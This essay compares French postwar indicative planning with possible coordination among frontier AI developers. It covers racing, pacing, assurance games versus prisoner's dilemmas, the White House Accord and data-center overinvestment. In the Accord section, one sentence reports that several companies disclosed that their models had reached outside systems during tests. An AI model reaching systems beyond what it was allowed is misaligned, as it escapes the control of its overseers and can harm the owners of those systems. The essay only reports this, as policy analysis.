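# Indicative planning as a way to coordinate frontier AI investment and slow racing

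## What indicative planning is and why it might apply to AI

Indicative planning is economic planning in which a government brings firms together and sets out forecasts and targets that the firms are free to ignore. France practiced it from 1946, when Jean Monnet took charge of a new Planning Commission (the Commissariat général du Plan). Around 1960, when the French economy was growing fast, Belgium adopted the French model and Britain borrowed from it. Nobody has yet tried the method on the companies that build advanced AI, but their situation resembles the one it was meant for. A few large firms are making very expensive, long-lived investments, and each has to guess what the others will do.

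A company deciding whether to build a steel mill needs to know how much steel the country will use in five years. That depends partly on what car makers, builders and rival steel companies are deciding at the same time, and no market sells that information. If the state collects everyone's intentions, checks that they are consistent and publishes the result, each firm can invest with a better idea of future supply and demand. But firms can't learn from even a good plan what someone will invent next year or what foreign customers will buy.

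Kindleberger (1967), in *French Planning*, described a French plan as showing the directions in which the economy ought to go, without setting specific targets for individual plants and firms. A growth figure in a French plan was partly a prediction and partly a wish. Pierre Massé, who headed the Planning Commission in the 1960s, said this too, and warned that a shortfall against the projection therefore didn't prove that the plan had failed. His point is reasonable, but it makes the plans very hard to evaluate.

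### What indicative planning is not

In Soviet-style command planning, the state gives each enterprise a quota and holds its managers responsible for missing it. Under France's indicative planning, a steelmaker that disliked the plan's figure for steel could build more or less than it implied. Some bankers and economists of the time thought this involved so little compulsion that it hardly counted as planning.

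An indicative plan includes a forecast of demand but no penalty for firms that depart from it. Ordinary regulation, by contrast, compels firms through general rules. A pollution limit applies to every plant of a certain type, whatever its owner intends to build, and firms that breach it are penalized. The regulator doesn't need to forecast demand or ask firms about their investment plans.

Indicative planning is hardest to distinguish from dirigisme, the French term for case-by-case state intervention. Kindleberger, following the economist S. Wickham, used the word for the interwar habit of constant interference in response to immediate problems, without systematic long-term aims. A plan was supposed to supply those aims, but the old habit survived alongside it. In August 1962 the French objected when General Motors closed a refrigerator plant at Gennevilliers and discharged 685 workers.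 Kindleberger also thought the state came close to giving orders in its dealings over a Citroën plant in Rennes, a steelworks in Dunkirk and the allocation of oil quotas. Because the state could grant or withhold credit and other favors, firms were sometimes less free to ignore the plan in practice than on paper.

### The French plans from Monnet to the Sixth Plan

Most of the dates and targets below for the first five plans come from Kindleberger, who wrote while the government was still preparing the Fifth Plan. The figure for the Fifth Plan comes from press accounts of the draft.

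| Plan | Years | Main aims | Growth target |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (Monnet Plan) | 1947–50, extended to 1952 | Modernize six basic sectors: coal, electricity, steel, cement, farm machinery and transport | Output 25% above the 1929 level by 1950 |
| Second | 1954–57 | Expand the whole economy; improve research, productivity and training | Separate goals for the economy and for each sector |
| Third | 1958–61 | Keep growing while correcting the balance of payments | 20% over four years |
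| Interim | 1960–61 | Make up for the slowdown of 1958–59 | 5.5% a year |
| Fourth | 1962–65 | Economic and social development, including housing, schools and lagging regions | 5.5% a year |
| Fifth | 1966–70 | Grow without overheating; make industry more competitive | 5% a year |
| Sixth | 1971–75 | Strengthen industry while holding down inflation | Strong growth |

France drew up the interim plan because the government had dropped its own target. The Third Plan set a growth target of about 5% a year, but it was not binding on the finance ministry or on steel companies. When France ran short of foreign currency in 1958, the government devalued the franc and cut the budget, and growth fell to about 1% a year.

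The plans' aims widened over these years, from six industries to schools and regional balance, but every plan was a plan for growth. Kindleberger concluded that the original essence of French planning was "pressure for expansion", and he compared its meetings to a revivalist prayer meeting, where businessmen picked up faith in growth from one another. Economists still dispute how much of the growth the plans caused. Some people now want AI companies to slow down, but Kindleberger reported that when the French planners tried to slow certain industries, businessmen ignored them and seemed not to suffer for it.

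### The AI side

A *frontier developer* is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, that trains the most capable AI models. Its main input is *compute*, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run models. A developer can use compute to serve customers, to make its next model more capable, or for safety, and much of the argument over AI policy is about how compute is divided among these uses.

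A company is *racing* when it develops AI faster, or with less care, than it would if its rivals were not doing the same. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns of a race to the bottom, in which companies sacrifice safety to get the next product out.

The proposed remedy is *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines it slightly differently, as moderating the time at which AIs above a given capability level are developed, and counts a temporary pause as one way to do that. Another of its options is to set legal minimums for how developers use their compute, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for building more capable models. Auditors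 with extensive access to the companies would check the figures. This is ordinary regulation. An indicative plan might instead publish the same 25% as a target, and a developer could then devote only 10% of its compute to safety research without breaking any law.

*Safety investment* is the money, staff and compute that a company spends on making models safe and checking that they are. The definition is hard to apply because much research makes a model both safer and more capable. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to have great difficulty distinguishing safety research from capabilities research. It proposes requiring companies to publish the results and most of the code from their safety compute, so that a company using that compute to improve its models would share the improvements with its competitors.

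### Three tasks for a plan

The task closest to French practice is matching data center construction to demand. Expensive chips sit idle if companies build too many data centers, and customers wait if they build too few or build where the grid can't supply enough power. Governments already publish capacity targets. The European Commission, for example, aims to triple the EU's data center capacity in five to seven years, according to a Centre for Future Generations submission on "special compute zones". Such a target is only part of an indicative plan. France's Planning Commission also asked firms what they intended to build, and repeatedly adjusted the figures until those for different industries agreed.

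A plan could also be used to slow racing. Developers would disclose what they intended to train and when, and a public body would publish a common schedule. Each company might then feel less need to rush. Finally, a plan could be used to raise safety investment, perhaps by publishing a shared estimate of the work needed and a target for what the industry should spend on it.

Whether published forecasts and targets could achieve any of this depends on why the companies aren't doing it already.

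### Why firms fail to cooperate

Suppose a developer wants to open a large data center in 2029, and an electricity company is deciding whether to build a power station nearby. Each project is a poor investment without the other, but if both go ahead, both companies gain and neither has a reason to back out. This is a *coordination problem*, in which firms would gain by matching their choices and fail to do so only because they don't know what the others will do. A credible plan may be enough to solve it, because once each firm believes the plan, following it is good business.

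Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to spend three more months testing a new model before release. Each would gladly test if the other did too, since neither would lose customers to the other and an accident would become less likely. But a developer that tests while its rival releases loses customers. This is an *assurance game*, in which each side prefers restraint if it is confident enough that the other will show restraint too. Two outcomes can last, one where both test and one where both rush. Information can help developers move from rushing to testing, but only if a nervous rival will believe it. An announced schedule is easy to make and easy to break, so it would probably have to come with some means of checking that developers follow it.

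The situation is much worse if a developer whose rival has stopped to test would rather release at once and take the rival's customers. Releasing is then the better choice whether the rival tests or releases, so both companies release and end up worse off than if both had tested. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, and sharing plans does not solve it. News that the rival intends to wait is, if anything, an opportunity to release first. The solution is to change what each company stands to gain or lose, through a penalty, a subsidy or the prospect that the rival will retaliate next time.

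The assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma differ in what a company would do if it were sure that its rival was holding back. That is hard to observe from outside, and people often call a situation a prisoner's dilemma without showing that it is one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the AI race a classic prisoner's dilemma because everyone may be safer slowing down together, while any lab or country that slows alone risks defeat. But that is equally true of an assurance game. To establish that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, one would also have to show that a lab would keep racing after everyone else had slowed.

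Public appeals don't settle the matter either. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatures suggest that many people in the industry would prefer a common slowdown to a common race, but players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer mutual restraint and still defect.

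The answer may well differ from task to task. Building data centers looks mostly like a coordination problem, except when a company overbuilds to get ahead of its rivals. Racing could be an assurance game for some companies and a prisoner's dilemma for others, and one determined racer might be enough to make the rest race too. Safety investment seems to be only partly a coordination problem. *Expert Survey* (2025), a report on research priorities in AI reliability and security, describes investment in that research as a coordination problem that government can ease by identifying what is needed and telling companies and researchers. This is plausible where two labs would otherwise duplicate each other's work or overlook the same gap, but less so where everyone can use the results for free, because each company can then wait for another to pay.

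### Has anyone proposed this for AI?

There seems to be no published proposal for indicative planning of the AI industry by that name, nor for a Monnet-style commission to carry it out. The comparison applies older economics to AI and has no established literature of its own. Writers on AI governance have tended to borrow from arms control instead. For instance, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) explores AI versions of the International Atomic Energy Agency and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, together with domestic regulation and a US-led public-private partnership among allies.

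Governments make plans for AI, but mainly to get more of it. The EU's Coordinated Plan on AI aimed for €20 billion in public and private funding by 2020, and about as much each year after that. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) suggests the plan may have been the first attempt by a group of countries at "light-touch" coordination on AI governance. The plan's main participants were national governments, whereas the French plans relied on firms. China's five-year plan for 2026–30 will extend the use of AI across industries, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026).

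Some proposals contain parts of indicative planning. The *Expert Survey* recommends that government list research gaps as official priorities, set up ways for companies and officials to share information, and offer tax incentives or subsidies. Together, the published priorities, the information sharing and the incentives to pursue those priorities make up most of an indicative plan for one kind of research. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose a way to slow down, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and coordinate a pause when the tests find them. Because test results trigger the pause, the scheme does not need a shared forecast of where the industry is heading.

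The nearest equivalent for pacing came from five state legislators, the lead sponsors of AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on the frontier labs to immediately establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that they would negotiate jointly and third parties could verify. As in France, rivals would negotiate without a law compelling them to. But the legislators gave the state no role in the negotiations and asked for no common forecast, and third-party verification went further than anything a French firm accepted by joining in a plan. They offered the framework as an addition to government action because they thought AI was likely to advance faster than governments could respond.

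## How the state and rival firms draw up a plan together

The state legislators who called for a pacing framework left the labs to negotiate it themselves. In France, a public body called the Planning Commission convened the meetings, supplied the statistics and wrote up the result. According to Kindleberger, it had no more than 35 professional staff and 140 employees in all, but some 3,000 people served on the commissions and working parties for the Fourth Plan (1962–65). Preparing a plan took at least three years, so work on each one began while the previous plan was still running.

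France created the Planning Commission partly because of American aid. French officials in Washington needed a more systematic statement of what France intended to do and what it needed from abroad, so in January 1946 the government merged several agencies into one under Monnet, its chief negotiator there. The commission issued its first publication in English as well as French, with Congress in mind.

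### From a growth rate to sector targets

A plan began with the choice of a growth rate for the whole economy. The Planning Commission and the Treasury, whose economic staffs overlapped, considered several rates, such as 3, 4.5 and 6% a year. Before choosing one, they consulted a section of the Economic and Social Council, an advisory body of interest-group representatives and intellectuals.

Consultation could change the plan's growth target. For the Fourth Plan, the experts proposed growth of 5% a year, and the Council got this raised to 5.5%. The difference compounds to about 2% more output over four years, and every industry's target depended on the growth rate. At first the higher rate looked lucky, because it helped the economy absorb the Europeans who returned from Algeria in 1962 and 1963. But by 1963 labor was short and wages were rising sharply, and that September the Treasury brought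 in measures to stabilize prices.

The government then added directives on matters that a growth rate doesn't settle, such as housing, education, regional balance and the balance of payments. The modernization commissions, made up of officials, employers and union representatives, began work only after these directives were set and the most political choices had been made. A steel executive could argue about how much steel 5.5% growth would take, but there was little use in arguing about the growth target itself.

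The Fourth Plan had 22 "vertical" commissions, each for one industry or activity, such as steel, chemicals, energy or tourism. Five "horizontal" commissions dealt with questions that cut across industries: general economics and finance, manpower, productivity, research and regional plans. Any commission could set up working parties on specific problems. The commission for the "transformation industries", which covered much of manufacturing, set up sixty.

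The commissions started with figures prepared for them. Economists at the finance ministry estimated what the national accounts would look like in the plan's final year. The national statistical institute supplied input-output tables, which show how much each industry buys from every other. A research center on consumption estimated how spending on different goods would rise with income. The planners forecast things that France could hardly control, such as exports, import prices and technical progress.

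The commissions then passed figures back and forth until their targets agreed. In an invented example with two industries, final customers want 90 units of electricity and 40 of steel. Making a unit of steel takes 0.2 units of electricity, and making a unit of electricity takes 0.1 units of steel. The electricity commission starts with a target of 90 and the steel commission with 40. But 40 units of steel take 8 units of electricity, and 90 units of electricity take 9 units of steel, so the commissions raise their targets to 98 and 49. The extra output needs inputs too, which brings the targets to 99.8 and 49.8. After a few more rounds they settle at 100 and 50, where each industry makes exactly what final customers and the other industry need.

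With a good input-output table, an economist could solve this example in one step. The meetings were useful because managers knew things that weren't in the table, such as which plants they meant to close. The horizontal commissions could also point out when the industries' combined targets required more workers or capital than France had. Kindleberger wrote that the figures went back and forth between the vertical commissions, the horizontal commissions, the working parties and the permanent staff until the planners could write a coherent plan. The planners hoped that firms that believed the finished table would invest to match it.

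Consistent figures can still be wrong. By 1963 it appeared the planners had underestimated how much labor the economy would need, or had overestimated how readily workers would leave regions with few jobs, such as Brittany. Employers were hiring more North Africans, Spaniards, Portuguese and Italians than the plan had allowed for.

By the Sixth Plan (1971–75), the planners had an economic model called Fifi, with about 2,000 equations and seven branches of the economy (Deleau and Malgrange, 1975, *Recent Trends in French Planning*). It let them make more projections than when they did much of the calculation by hand. Between March 1968 and September 1969, before the wider consultation, officials made the first projection by extending past trends to see what would happen if nothing changed.

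Fifi's design also made some conclusions more likely than others. Its builders assumed that world markets largely fixed the prices of French manufactures. In the model, therefore, ordinary government stimulus raised imports but did little for employment, while anything that raised manufacturers' cash flow did a lot for employment and growth. Some people accused the planners of using the model to justify the view that what was good for industry was good for France. The assumption may have been reasonable for an open economy, but whoever builds the model for a plan has considerable influence over the plan before negotiations begin. The same would be true of a model of AI progress.

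### Who had a say

Besides the commissions, the plan went to two advisory bodies, the Economic and Social Council, with almost 200 members, and the High Planning Council, with 60. The latter included ministers and the heads of the employers' federation, the chamber of commerce and the trade union groups. On paper, the consultation was broad. Deleau and Malgrange called preparing the plan in public a major original feature of French planning, since officials elsewhere in the West did much more of the work alone.

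Parliament, however, was involved late or not at all. The government adopted the First and Third Plans by administrative order. It sent the Fourth Plan to Parliament as the last step, and after a heated debate the members won some changes in favor of farmers and regional projects. By then the planners had spent years making the figures agree, and a large change to one target would have meant revising many others. The government submitted the Fifth Plan before its details were final, so that members could influence it while it was still easy to change. Even then, Parliament could approve a program of public works in the plan and later decline to fund it.

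Unions had seats on the commissions and on the High Planning Council, but Deleau and Malgrange judged that successive plans had only a weak influence on them and on other groups outside government and business. While preparing the Fifth Plan, the planners hoped to use the procedure to arrange medium-term contracts between these groups, particularly on wages and prices, and there was a conference on incomes in 1963. Nothing came of the idea, and the Sixth Plan dropped it.

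Small firms had some part in the procedure, since artisans had their own vertical commission. But research by the economists Carré, Dubois and Malinvaud, which Deleau and Malgrange cite, found that only very big firms knew the plan's detailed projections, so a small manufacturer could hardly adjust its investment to them.

### Cohen's two plans in one

In *Modern Capitalist Planning* (1977), the American scholar Stephen Cohen explained this gap between the broad procedure and its narrow reach by arguing that French planning was two plans in one. The first was the *concerted economy* (économie concertée), a close and informal partnership between state officials and the managers of large firms, in which unions took part more in theory than in practice. The second was a table of targets for the whole economy. He thought the partnership was effective but the table of targets was fragile.

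A few officials and a few steel executives can agree on a new mill and revise the agreement the next year if demand disappoints. In one form of agreement that Kindleberger described, a firm set out its investment plans in a letter, and the finance and industry ministries replied with their approval and said what they would do to help. A general table is much harder to keep up to date. If wages jump or the government devalues the currency, hundreds of figures become wrong at once, and the planners need years to produce a new set.

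The Sixth Plan partly supports Cohen. Its planners stopped trying to coordinate private firms' decisions through detailed projections, but they kept the commissions, which still had about 3,000 participants. But Deleau and Malgrange thought the purpose of the meetings had changed by then. As planning narrowed to the government's own policies, the state came to use consultation to test how different groups would react, and the search for consensus among them faded.

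If Cohen was right, the part of French planning that worked best was also the least open, the least representative and the most exposed to the charge that planning bred cartels. People who want to borrow the French method for AI usually have in mind its published forecasts and wide consultation, which have a weaker record.

### The White House Accord

The closest AI has come to a French planning meeting was in Washington on September 29, 2026, when President Donald Trump met the heads of several large companies and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six of them. The signatories were the chief executives Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sundar Pichai of Google, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here is the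 president's preferred name for AI.

The document is very short. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counted two pages, one of them for signatures. In it the companies commit themselves to "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems.
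2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company acts on them.

The Accord's mention of hacking was topical, since Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, pointed out that the six companies had already adopted several of the Accord's practices. This makes it hard to tell how much the Accord will change, even if the companies keep every promise in it.

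The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, 2026, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The signatories wrote that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. For now, the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, and the vice president praised that approach that day (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

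The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices as models become more capable. This part of the Accord most resembles French planning, because it could turn a single summit into a standing commission. But the meetings are about making each company's models safe, whereas a French vertical commission met to discuss how much its industry should produce.

The accord contains no forecast, investment target or agreed pace of development, judging by the long extracts in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The lack of an agreed pace is striking because, according to the same article, the summit followed suggestions from technology executives to slow frontier development or risk losing control. Amodei, the best-known advocate of slowing down, signed anyway and afterward told reporters that ways of dealing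 with AI's risks were "still under discussion".

The participants disagreed about whether more should follow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", whereas David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, treated it as an accomplishment in itself. Zuckerberg also described it as a start. On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members.

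### How the Accord differs from a French plan

| | Fourth French Plan | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who convenes | The Planning Commission, with about 140 staff | The president |
| Who attends | About 3,000 people, including officials, employers and union representatives | The heads of six companies |
| What figures they share | A growth rate, and estimates of output, labor and investment by sector | None in the reported text |
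| What they agree | Targets for each sector in the plan's final year | Controls and audits inside each company |
| Role of the legislature | Debates the plan and changes parts of it | None, though later laws are possible |

The largest difference is that the reported text doesn't commit the signatories to share any of the figures a plan needs, either with each other or with the government. To draw up even a rough plan, AI companies would have to say how much compute they expect to have, how much electricity it will need, when they mean to start their largest training runs and how much they will spend on safety. Someone would then have to add up the answers and show the companies the result.

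The US government collects some information from developers but doesn't return it in a form they could plan with. On August 4, 2026, eight weeks before the Accord, the White House and leading companies agreed on a voluntary framework that lets the companies give the government a new model to review for up to 30 days before release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that the administration did not intend to publish the framework. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, and the tests for this may be classified. Such secrecy may be sensible when officials are checking whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but an indicative plan can't guide companies that aren't allowed to read it. That is also a reason to doubt whether a body under the director of national intelligence could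 do the Planning Commission's job.

Who takes part also matters. Nvidia's presence brought a major supplier together with its customers, as might have happened in France, but no electricity company or union signed the Accord. Their absence is probably fine for a discussion of how to audit models, but a plan for data centers would be of little use without the companies that supply the power.

Smaller AI companies already have complaints like those one might expect from small French manufacturers. Nolan's source said only a handful of firms attended the discussion of the August framework. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Some of the companies that make them fear customers will turn to government-approved closed models. Small French firms mostly risked missing a useful forecast, but a small AI lab could lose business because of rules it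 had no part in writing.

Other critics objected to how the government made these arrangements. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a frontier AI bill, wants a civilian agency to do this work where people can see and question it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the August framework a "de facto licensing regime". His worry also applied in France, where a firm that depended on the state's favor could find it unwise to ignore a voluntary plan.

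If 35 professionals could run a plan for the entire French economy, a small office could probably handle a dozen or so AI companies and their main suppliers. Drawing up the plan fast enough would be harder. An AI plan that took three years to prepare, starting in late 2023 when ChatGPT was a year old, would only now be ready, and most of its assumptions would be badly out of date. The French commissions eventually moved from meeting once per plan to meeting every year. An AI plan would need revising at least that often, and would probably have to cover far fewer figures than the French plans did.

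The industry's other arrangements would not tell a developer when a rival plans to train its next model. In 2023 seven companies voluntarily committed at the White House to share information about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*. That summer Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and best practices. Through channels like these, a developer might learn that a rival's existing model has a dangerous new ability.

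## How a shared forecast can align firms' investment

AI companies would want to know each other's building plans because a data center that makes money when one company builds it may lose money when four do. The Oxford economist G. B. Richardson, in *Information and Investment* (1960), thought every competitive industry had this problem. Textbooks assumed that firms enter a highly profitable industry until profits return to normal. Richardson asked how a firm could know whether to enter. A firm that sees an opportunity open to everyone has to assume that its rivals see it too, and the opportunity is good only if most of them stay out, so no firm can safely count on the profit.

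According to Richardson, as quoted by Amendola, Bruno and Gaffard (2008), an investment is profitable only if competing investment stays below a critical limit and complementary investment, meaning the other projects it depends on, is large enough. For a data center, the competing investment is rival data centers, and the complementary investment includes power stations.

### Four firms and 12 gigawatts

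Suppose that in 2030 customers will want 12 gigawatts of new data centers (a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor). Four companies could each build any amount, and all of them know what total demand will be. Each builds enough to meet the demand it expects the other three to leave unmet. A company that expects each rival to build *e* gigawatts therefore builds 12 − 3*e*, or nothing if that is negative.

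| Each company expects each rival to build | So each company builds | Total built |
|---|---|---|
| 2 GW | 6 GW | 24 GW |
| 2.5 GW | 4.5 GW | 18 GW |
| 3 GW | 3 GW | 12 GW |
| 3.5 GW | 1.5 GW | 6 GW |
| 4 GW | 0 | 0 |

The companies' expectations come true only in the middle row. Small mistakes add up, because each of the four companies makes the same mistake about three rivals. If they all expect 0.1 gigawatts too little from each rival, together they build 1.2 gigawatts too much. *Information, Similar and Complementary Assets, and Innovation Policy* draws the same conclusion from Richardson, that firms that don't know their competitors' plans will either overinvest or underinvest.

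Experience may not teach companies what to expect from their rivals. Suppose demand grows by another 12 gigawatts in every period, and each of the four companies expects its rivals to build what they built last time. If they start out expecting 2.9 gigawatts from each rival, close to the correct figure of 3, each company builds 3.3 gigawatts, then 2.1, then 5.7, then nothing, and then 12, so that together they build 48 in the last period. Real managers would notice the pattern before it got that bad, but they would still need a reason to expect 3 gigawatts from each rival rather than some other number.

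Real companies also differ from one another, which makes the problem easier. Richardson thought markets coped partly because one firm often hears of an opportunity before the rest. Nightingale, in *Information and Co-ordination in an Effective Competitive Process*, argues that private information, the passage of time and differing expectations solve at least part of the problem. He credits this answer to Jack Downie, an Oxford contemporary of Richardson's. If one company has the only site with power available and visibly starts building 6 gigawatts there, the others know that 6 remain. AI companies do differ in their sites, chips and customers, so the earlier example exaggerates their difficulty. But they react to much the same news at much the same time, which is when Richardson's problem is worst.

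### Why today's prices are not enough

Massé, the French planning commissioner, came to a similar problem by looking at prices. He made his case to economists in *The French plan and economic theory* (1965) and to the general public in *Le Plan ou l'Anti-hasard* (1965), roughly "the plan, or anti-chance". He accepted that prices work well when firms can respond quickly. If the price of shirts rises, for example, factories make more shirts within weeks and the price falls again.

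A steelworks takes years to build. When a firm starts one because steel prices are high, the new plant can't lower those prices until it opens. Meanwhile, other firms respond to the same prices by building steelworks of their own. When all the plants open, there is too much steel and investment collapses. Massé concluded that firms following current prices invest most when demand is already strong, which makes booms and slumps worse.

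In principle, a futures market could prevent this. If companies could sell 2030 data center capacity today, the four in the example would offer 24 gigawatts, the price for 2030 would fall, and some of them would withdraw their offers before starting construction. They wouldn't have to guess what their rivals intended. But most goods can't be sold several years ahead because no market for that exists, and customers who don't yet know what they will want are unlikely to create one.

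Gérard Debreu, a mathematical economist, had described a complete set of such markets. People would trade every good for every date and every possible outcome, so a raincoat delivered only if it rains and one delivered only if it doesn't would be separate goods with separate prices. Massé admired the theory but thought it hopeless in practice. Consumers would have to buy their food, clothes and cars for all future years in advance, at prices that depended on how many children they went on to have and whether Britain joined the Common Market. He said forecasting is a profession like any other, and that this scheme would leave it to consumers, who are the least equipped to do it.

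In Massé's view, firms already had a more practical substitute in market research. A careful steelmaker studies its suppliers, customers and competitors, but it will probably neglect industries that seem remote. Yet farm incomes eventually affect steel sales through demand for tractors, and oil exploration does so through demand for pipe. Massé's plan was market research for the whole country at once. He called it a "reducer of uncertainty", and added that it would not eliminate uncertainty.

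The British economist James Meade gave this idea its most rigorous form in *The Theory of Indicative Planning* (1970). He treated the plan as a substitute for the missing futures markets. In the ideal case, everyone reports what they would buy and sell at a proposed set of future prices, and the planners adjust the prices until the amounts match. Everyone then knows what prices to expect. Meade showed that a perfect plan would lead to the same investments as a complete set of futures markets. Unlike futures contracts, however, the plan would not bind anyone. A company that told the planners it would sell 6 gigawatts could change its mind without having to deliver them or pay.

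### What publishing a forecast adds

In the example, the four companies need a forecast of supply rather than demand, since they all already know that customers will want 12 gigawatts. Suppose each company plans to build 6 gigawatts, and a planner collects the plans and publishes the total of 24. Every company then knows that the industry is about to build twice what customers will want.

The companies could still cut too much. If each takes its rivals' 18 gigawatts as settled, all four will cancel their projects and nobody will build. They would reach the right total if each cut its plan from 6 gigawatts to 3, which would remove the 12-gigawatt excess. A second round of reports would show whether they had. This risk is a good reason to hold meetings rather than just publish a number, and it helps explain why the French commissions passed their figures back and forth.

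But someone still has to decide how much each company cuts, because many combinations of plans add up to 12. The four companies could plan 3 each, one could plan 6 and the others 2 each, or one could plan all 12. The French plans set no targets for individual firms, which Massé thought gave the economy flexibility and freedom. Kindleberger reported the fear that firms would divide the industry's target into fixed market shares, as a cartel does. He observed that collusion removes uncertainty "more thoroughly" than information does.

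Each company also has to believe the forecast, and believe that its rivals believe it. If three companies trust the plan and build 3 gigawatts each, the fourth does best by building 3 as well. But if the fourth suspects that the others will build only 2 each, it builds 6, and the total is 15 instead of 12. Kindleberger thought that planners could win this trust only if their forecasts proved correct, which encouraged them to make side agreements with firms or tolerate cartels.

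A published forecast of what each company will build comes true only if companies that believe it choose to build that amount. If the planner announces that every company will build 2 gigawatts, every company builds 6 and the forecast is wrong. A company that expects each rival to build *e* gigawatts builds 12 − 3*e*, so the only forecast that comes true is 3 gigawatts, the value for which 12 − 3*e* = *e*.

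When investments are complementary, by contrast, many different forecasts can come true if firms believe them. Suppose a power company builds as much as it expects data centers to use, and data center companies build as much as they expect to be able to power. They will build 8 gigawatts if they all believe a forecast of 8, and 12 if they all believe a forecast of 12. Massé saw something like this when he ran investment at Électricité de France, the state electricity company. The Monnet Plan set a target of 39.5 billion kilowatt-hours, when the best year before the war had been 21 billion. He recalled that the target came as a shock, and thought it would have met with paralyzing skepticism without the coordinated effort the plan announced. By the mid-1960s France was using more than twice the target.

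When firms invest according to a shared forecast, their investment can make it come true and so hide its errors. If customers would have bought 12 gigawatts but firms built only the 8 that were forecast, the forecast would still look accurate. Writing about French planning in general, Kindleberger argued that any plan tends to confirm itself, so hitting the targets doesn't show that they were the best ones.

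*Economic planning for market economies* (1985) models an economy in which many levels of activity are possible, depending on what firms expect, and an indicative plan can shift those expectations. In the model, the best plan does better than one that is merely self-fulfilling. A government may therefore be tempted to publish a forecast for its effect rather than its accuracy. This may work if firms trust the government, but companies that discover a forecast was really what the government hoped for will discount the next one.

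### Firms that want more than their share

So far each company has wanted only to serve the demand its rivals leave. Suppose instead that customers will spend $120 billion a year on data center capacity, however much is built, and that four companies split this money in proportion to their capacity. Each gigawatt costs $6 billion a year. If each company builds 3 gigawatts, each takes in $30 billion, spends $18 billion and makes a profit of $12 billion. If one builds 4 while the others build 3, it takes in four-thirteenths of the money, or about $36.9 billion, and its profit rises to about $12.9 billion. If each builds 4, each makes a profit of only $6 billion.

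Here every company knows the demand, believes the plan and still has a reason to break it. Yang, Xia and Shi use a more general model, in which firms also share the industry's return in proportion to their capacity, to explain why overcapacity recurs in so many industries. In their model, firms can pay to find out how large the market is before they commit to investing. This helps explain why real companies so often skip the demand studies they are supposed to do. A public forecast could replace the missing study, but it would not remove the reward for taking business from rivals.

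Japan's ten-year plan of 1960 included a target of doubling industrial capacity by 1970. According to Kindleberger, each highly aggressive competitor responded by doubling its own capacity in a single year, and serious inflation followed. Those firms seem to have believed the growth forecast completely. A forecast would be even less likely to work with an AI company that wants to be first, rather than just to meet demand.

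### Misreporting

If a plan affects what rivals build, companies have a reason to lie to the planner. One of the four companies in the 12-gigawatt example could report that it will build 6. If its rivals believe this, they divide the other 6 among themselves, and the company gets twice the share it would have had. It could get the same result by persuading them that demand will be only 8 gigawatts, because they would then build 2 each, leaving 6 of the real 12. If all four companies report 6 and believe each other, nobody builds anything. More likely, nobody believes the reports and the plan is worthless.

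Companies have less reason to exaggerate demand. *The Capacity Expansion Process in a Growing Oligopoly*, a study of the corn wet milling industry, points out that a firm gains little by making its rivals too optimistic, since they will overbuild and the glut will hurt everyone. But a firm also wants investors to be optimistic, and it can't easily give them a high forecast and a planner a low one if both will become public. AI companies that depend on outside money probably face this pressure more than most, so a planner should expect their demand forecasts to be too high even when they aren't trying to mislead one another.

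Edmond Malinvaud, an economist who worked with Massé's Planning Commission in the 1960s, designed a procedure for a planner and firms to exchange information. In *Edmond Malinvaud and the theory of decentralised planning*, Andreff (2026) recounts his advice that a planner who wants accurate answers should ask each firm for only a few numbers, over only a few rounds. Soviet planners sent out huge questionnaires, which encouraged enterprises to supply false data. French planners never used Malinvaud's model, but the advice is sensible.

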